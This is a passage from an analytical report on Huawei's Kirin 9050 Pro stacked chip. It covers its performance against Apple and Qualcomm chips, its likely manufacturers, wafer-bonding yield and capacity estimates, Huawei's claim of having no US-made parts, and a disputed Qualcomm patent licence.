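In multi-core tests, the gap is close to Bernstein's figure of three years, although it narrowed by about half a year instead of a whole one. In single-core tests, Huawei is more than six years behind and has barely narrowed the gap, because its 14% gain was only slightly larger than Apple's typical annual gain.

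An extrapolation that far back could easily be off by a year, but a comparison with Apple's M1, from 2020, supports it. SemiAnalysis found the M1's large core 57% faster than the prime core of the Kirin 9030 Pro in integer work. After a 14% improvement, Huawei's core would still have to be 38% faster to match the M1's. The M1 is a computer chip, but Apple used the same core design in that year's iPhones at a slightly lower clock speed. Even if the Kirin is 10 to 15% faster than Geekerwan measured, the single-core lag would still be about five and a half years.

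The multi-core lag is much smaller than the single-core lag because Huawei can make up for slow cores by using more of them. The Kirin has nine, while the A17 Pro has six. Stacking makes room for more cores but does much less for the speed of each one. Which lag matters more depends on the task. Opening apps and browsing the web depend heavily on single-core speed, so "three years" understates how far the phone trails an iPhone in how fast it feels.

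### The Apple and Qualcomm chips of autumn 2026

A customer choosing a phone in late 2026 would compare the Kirin with newer chips than the A17 Pro, such as Apple's A20 Pro, a 2 nm chip released the same autumn. According to Jin, Bernstein puts the Kirin about 30% behind the A20 Pro and describes the Kirin's performance as comparable to 4 nm-class chips.

The 30% gap is very unlikely to refer to single-core speed. If it did, the A20 Pro would score about 2,590 on one core, less than the A17 Pro of 2023. If the gap refers to multi-core speed, the A20 Pro would score about 11,660, or 15% more than the A19 Pro, which is in line with Apple's usual yearly progress. If Apple's single-core speed also rose at its usual pace, the A20 Pro would score about 3,830 on one core, more than twice the Kirin's score.

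Qualcomm's new flagship is the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 Pro, two generations newer than the chip in Geekerwan's game comparison. Gizchina's *Honor Magic 9 Pro Max Hits Geekbench With Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 Pro* (2026) reported a Geekbench entry in September that showed the chip running at 5.01 GHz, 62% higher than the Kirin's top clock speed.

Clock speeds of different designs aren't directly comparable, because one core may do more work per cycle than another. But Huawei has no advantage in work per cycle. Its old prime core did about as much as Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021, and the new one does at most about 10% more. Huawei doesn't plan to pass 5 GHz until 2031.

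## Who makes the chip, with what yield and in what volume

Huawei has to rely on manufacturers in China for its phone chips, while Apple and Qualcomm use TSMC. Huawei has published much less about these manufacturers than about its own design. The table lists the steps in making a Kirin 9050 Pro, starting with the best documented.

| Step | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | HiSilicon, Huawei's chip arm | Huawei's papers and briefings |
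| Upper wafer (compute) | SMIC, very probably | Teardowns of earlier Kirins, and Huawei's statement that the process is unchanged |
| Lower wafer | SMIC, probably | Die photographs, but no published measurement of the process |
| Packaging | Probably a company in China | TechInsights' report on the Kirin 9030 Pro |
| Wafer bonding | Not established | Huawei mentions only "industry partners" |
| Memory chips in the package | Not established | |

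There is strong but indirect evidence that SMIC makes the chip. SMIC has been Huawei's partner for Kirin chips since production resumed in 2023, according to Yicai Global, and Huawei says the new chip uses the same process as the Kirin 9030 Pro. Switching foundries would also have meant redesigning every standard cell in the same year that Huawei's engineers were learning to fold circuits. The evidence is weaker for the lower die than for the compute die, because the lower die may use an older process.

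The best evidence on packaging comes from the previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro. TechInsights describes it as "fully manufactured in China" and found the memory in a second package on top of the processor, with a thin wiring board between them. TechInsights also found several changes that it believes help cool the processor. Huawei may have kept the memory on top, but it would then sit directly in the path of the heat leaving the top of the stack. That gave Huawei a reason to change the package, and perhaps the company that assembles it.

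It is unclear which company bonds the wafers, a step LogicFolding depends on. According to 雷峰网, Xu Songyu said at the October briefing that "no one company" could work out all the answers alone. Its account mentions Huawei's industry partners but doesn't name them. SMIC could bond the wafers itself, as TSMC does for its own stacked chips, or ship finished wafers to a specialist. Hybrid bonding needs surfaces nearly as clean as those in a chip factory, so an ordinary packaging plant couldn't easily do it.

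### Bonding whole wafers or single dies

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 525 dies the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine aligns two wafers once and joins all the die pairs together, whereas in die-to-wafer bonding it picks up and aligns each die separately.

Cutting a wafer before bonding also creates dust. A speck one micrometre across can hold two surfaces apart over a much larger area, and at a pitch of 1.5 µm that area contains many pads. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins the surfaces before cutting, which makes very fine pitches easier to achieve.

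The method joins some good dies to bad ones and requires dies of equal size on both wafers. Even if the circuits on the lower tier needed only half the space, Huawei had to pay for a full-sized lower die. This could help explain why that die looks too large for the caches and interfaces that analysts have identified on it. Huawei may have filled the spare area with extra memory or left some of it empty.

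Export controls may have mattered more than either cost. Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang says wafer-to-wafer machines are easier for China to buy and names Austria's EV Group as the leading company for them, according to TechSoda. He lists the Netherlands, home to the major die-placement machine maker Besi, among the countries that strictly control exports of die-placement machines. Austria isn't on that list.

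### Toolmakers and proven suppliers

Yang also says the third phase of the Big Fund, China's state semiconductor fund, enabled two Chinese equipment makers, Naura and Piotech, to supply hybrid-bonding tools that can handle the 1.5 µm pitch LogicFolding needs. He describes this as Huawei's hedge in case future restrictions make EV Group's machines unavailable too.

This doesn't show that any of the three companies' machines bonded a Kirin 9050 Pro. Yang was speaking in July, before anyone outside Huawei could open the chip, and his other figures don't match it well. His example, a chip of four square centimetres whose signal connections rise from about 12,000 to over a million, would have some 2,500 connections per mm², while the Kirin has between 41,000 and 62,000. He was probably talking about hybrid bonding in general, so his remarks about toolmakers are better evidence of who sells bonding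 machines than of who equipped Huawei's partners.

"Hybrid-bonding tools" can also mean several kinds of machine. The wafers need polishing, cleaning, surface treatment, alignment, heating and inspection, and different companies often supply the equipment for different steps. A factory could align its wafers on an Austrian machine and heat them in a Chinese furnace, so even a confirmed sale by Naura or Piotech would not show how much of the line is Chinese.

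*Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes on 16 October, reported that China's largest chip equipment makers were "buying their way" into hybrid bonding, which Besi and ASML are also pursuing. Analysts cited in the article say the stakes are different for Chinese companies because denser stacking is one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap while US controls limit access to the tools for smaller transistors.

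The timing is a mild reason to doubt Yang's account that Huawei already had a complete set of Chinese bonding tools. The Kirin 9050 Pro had been on sale for a month when the article appeared, and its manufacturers must have chosen their machines long before. If the biggest Chinese toolmakers were still buying expertise in October, the manufacturers may well have used imported machines to bond the first chips. But companies also make acquisitions to expand a business they already have.

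### How stacking multiplies defects

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a stack, both dies and the bond between them have to work, so the yields multiply. Suppose that 80% of the dies on each wafer are good and that 95% of the bonds succeed:

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.61

About 61% of the stacks work, even though each step seems fairly reliable. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would produce working stacks from 76% of the positions (0.80 × 0.95), or 25% more working chips from the same two wafers.

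The real loss may be smaller, because this example assumes that faults on the two wafers fall in unrelated places, and bad dies often cluster near the edge. A bad die bonded to another bad die doesn't waste a good one. If the bad dies on both wafers lined up perfectly, the yield would also reach 76%. It could never exceed the yield of the worse wafer.

The next table extends the example to other die yields and to a third tier, which Huawei may add around 2031. Each bond again has a 95% chance of success.

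| Good dies on each wafer | Working two-tier stacks | Working three-tier stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47% | 31% |
| 80% | 61% | 46% |
| 90% | 77% | 66% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

Huawei claims a yield near 100% for its connections, with spares replacing faulty ones. If every bond in the example succeeded, the two-tier yield would rise only from 61% to 64%. Raising the share of good dies from 80% to 90% would help far more. The quality of SMIC's wafers therefore affects the chip's cost more than the last few per cent of bonding yield.

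### Huawei's claim of a better yield than before

Caixin reported in early June that He Tingbo had also claimed that the yield of the whole chip, Kirin 2026, was already slightly better than its predecessor's. The claim is bold because, as Caixin notes, a stack's yield is the product of its wafers' yields.

A standard formula shows how bold:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The Kirin 9030 Pro has an area of about 1.40 cm². The new chip has 2.41 cm² of silicon over its two dies, and a fatal defect in either one ruins the stack. Even with perfect bonding, SMIC would have to cut D to 58% of its old value (1.40 / 2.41) to match the Kirin 9030 Pro's yield, whatever that yield was.

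That isn't impossible. SMIC had more time to improve N+3. If it made the lower die on N+2, it used a process it had been running since at least 2023. Large memories usually have spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones, so a die that is mostly cache can work despite many defects that would ruin a logic die. The required improvement would also be smaller if the defects were clustered.

Huawei can also sell some chips with defects. Chip companies commonly switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a lower model, and the plain Kirin 9050 could be such a chip. If Huawei counted these chips as good, the reported yield would be higher than the yield of fully working Pros.

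The comparison may also depend on timing. In June the new chip was three months from launch, and Huawei may have compared it with the Kirin 9030 Pro at the same stage of development, when SMIC was still new to N+3. A small improvement on a poor early yield would be much easier than one on the yield of a process after a year of production.

Xu's comments in October suggest that Huawei still wants a better yield. He recalled that at the start nobody knew whether high-yield mass production was possible, but said that results at every stage had met or exceeded expectations, according to Yicai Global. Asked about yield, he said that Huawei would raise it with its partners, and 雷峰网 lists yield beside heat as a problem the company can't avoid. The claim that the yield is slightly better than the predecessor's is plausible on this evidence, but the yield could still be low.

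### How many wafers a folded chip takes

The size of the dies allows an estimate of how much factory capacity folding uses. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The table applies this formula to both chips and uses the yields from the example above, 80% for dies and 95% for bonds. Neither is a measured yield.

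| | Kirin 9030 Pro (flat) | Kirin 9050 Pro (folded) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 449 | 525 |
| Dies in each chip | 1 | 2 |
| Working chips per wafer processed | 359 | 160 |
| Wafers for a million working chips | 2,800 | 6,300 |

On these assumptions, a folded chip takes 2.25 times as much wafer capacity as the flat one. Even with perfect yields, it would take 1.7 times as much. The difference in cost could be smaller if the lower wafers come from a simpler and cheaper process, but bonding and thinning the wafers add costs.

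This would be a good reason to save folded chips for expensive phones, as Huawei did. Huawei also put the first ones in a tri-fold, more than three weeks before it needed many more for the Mate 90 Pro Max. Both choices are consistent with folded chips being scarce, but they don't prove it.

But Huawei also kept the Kirin 9030 Pro, which wasn't folded, for the top phones of the Mate 80 series. Phone makers often use their best processor to persuade customers to buy a more expensive model. High cost would also keep a chip out of cheaper phones, just as scarcity would. So the choice of models is consistent with a limited supply but is only weak evidence for it.

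Early sales don't settle the matter either. Roughly 108,000 people bought the most popular Pro Max version in the first four days, and in the example their phones would have needed chips from about 680 wafers. Huawei could have stockpiled those chips slowly over the summer. Steady sales of several million phones would be a much harder test.

Other products may compete for the same capacity. According to Caixin, Huawei has also applied LogicFolding to the Kunpeng 950, a server processor, with a projected density gain of 33%. Server chips tend to be larger than phone chips, and larger dies lose more yield when defects multiply.

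### The figure of 100 million Kirin products

Huawei said in October that it had shipped more than 100 million Kirin products since 2023. That total is almost no help in estimating how many folded chips have shipped, because it covers about three years of flat chips and only a month of folded ones. Customers bought about 270,000 Mate 90 phones in the first four days, which would be less than 0.3% of the total even if every phone had a folded chip.

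A hundred million products in 37 or 38 months is an average of nearly 2.7 million a month. If all the chips had been as large as the Kirin 9030 Pro and 80% of them had worked, SMIC would have needed about 7,400 wafers a month. Making the same number of folded chips would take about 16,700. The true figures depend on the mix of chips and on yields that neither company publishes, but Huawei can't simply fold every Kirin because SMIC would have to process more than twice as many wafers for the same number of phones.

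### The claim of no US-made components

A week after the launch, Amir (2026) reported in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* Huawei's claim that the Kirin 9050 Pro contains nothing made in the United States. The claim is easy to believe because HiSilicon designed the chip, SMIC very probably made the wafers, and TechInsights had already described the previous chip as fully made in China.

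It is also narrower than it sounds, because a chip can contain no American components and still depend on American technology. Amir points out that Huawei had already declared its phones "America-free" in 2019. TSMC was then making the Kirin processors in Taiwan. A year later, the US government cut off that supply with a rule about American manufacturing equipment, even though the finished chips contained no American parts.

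SMIC could be similarly dependent. American companies are among the leading makers of machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and SMIC bought such machines before the controls tightened. The most advanced DUV lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. If Huawei's partners used EV Group's bonding machines, production would also depend on Austrian technology.

Huawei probably also depends on foreign design software. American companies lead the market for the programs that lay out chips, and Huawei's own tools for folding are still early versions. Huawei could have designed the chip entirely with Chinese software, but a claim about components isn't evidence of that.

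Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Analysts who take a phone apart can often tell from markings and layout who made a memory chip or a radio part, but they can't tell which company's machine etched a layer or which program routed a wire.

Losing access to tools and software would affect Huawei differently from losing access to parts. A phone maker that loses a parts supplier may have to stop production once its stock runs out. A factory that loses a tool supplier can keep using the machines it owns, at least until they need spare parts or service, but will find it hard to buy more. Reliance on American tools in SMIC's factories would therefore limit how fast production of folded chips can grow, even if no phone contains an American component.

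### The Qualcomm agreement

On 5 October Huawei (2026) announced a patent agreement with Qualcomm. Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported the same day that Qualcomm would license the patents underpinning LogicFolding, and that the deal "helps validate" Huawei's chipmaking. A day later, a Qualcomm spokesperson called reports of a link to LogicFolding "not accurate", in an English statement obtained by the analyst Max Weinbach and quoted by IT之家. IT之家 also reported that Qualcomm posted a similar statement on its website.

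The denial didn't reach everyone. Downing repeated Bloomberg's report on 7 October in an article about the chip's teardown.

The agreement itself is broad. The full announcement, available as WebWire's *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement*, describes two parts:

- Each company licenses its patents to the other in fields including 5G, computing, AI and networking.
- Qualcomm buys certain of Huawei's US patents on computing, AI, networking and other technologies.

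The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it. LogicFolding doesn't appear in the announcement, and executives from both companies talked mainly about mobile networks. Huawei's Alan Fan singled out polar codes, a method 5G uses to correct transmission errors, and Qualcomm's John Han called the deal a success for his company's 5G licensing programme.

The terms are confidential, so it isn't clear who pays whom. Qualcomm told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 that reports of it being the net payer were also wrong, and that the patents it is buying don't concern cellular technology (*高通与华为达成专利许可协议后回应传言*, 2026). The newspaper says the two companies have had licensing deals since the 4G era, and that these have moved from mostly one-way licences towards exchanges as Huawei has gained more patents.

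Bloomberg and Qualcomm may differ so sharply because the licence covers whole fields. "Computing" could include some patents on stacked logic even if neither company cared about them, and a reporter could then describe the deal as covering LogicFolding. Qualcomm's denial makes it unlikely that those patents were an important part of the deal, but without the list of patents, nobody outside the two companies can rule out that the licence includes a few of them.

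In either case, the agreement isn't a competitor's endorsement of LogicFolding, as it first appeared to be. Even if Bloomberg's account were right, the agreement wouldn't be strong evidence of one, because a licence wouldn't commit Qualcomm to building folded chips. To build one like Huawei's, Qualcomm would also need a foundry that can bond logic wafers at a similar pitch, which is much finer than that of TSMC's SoIC.
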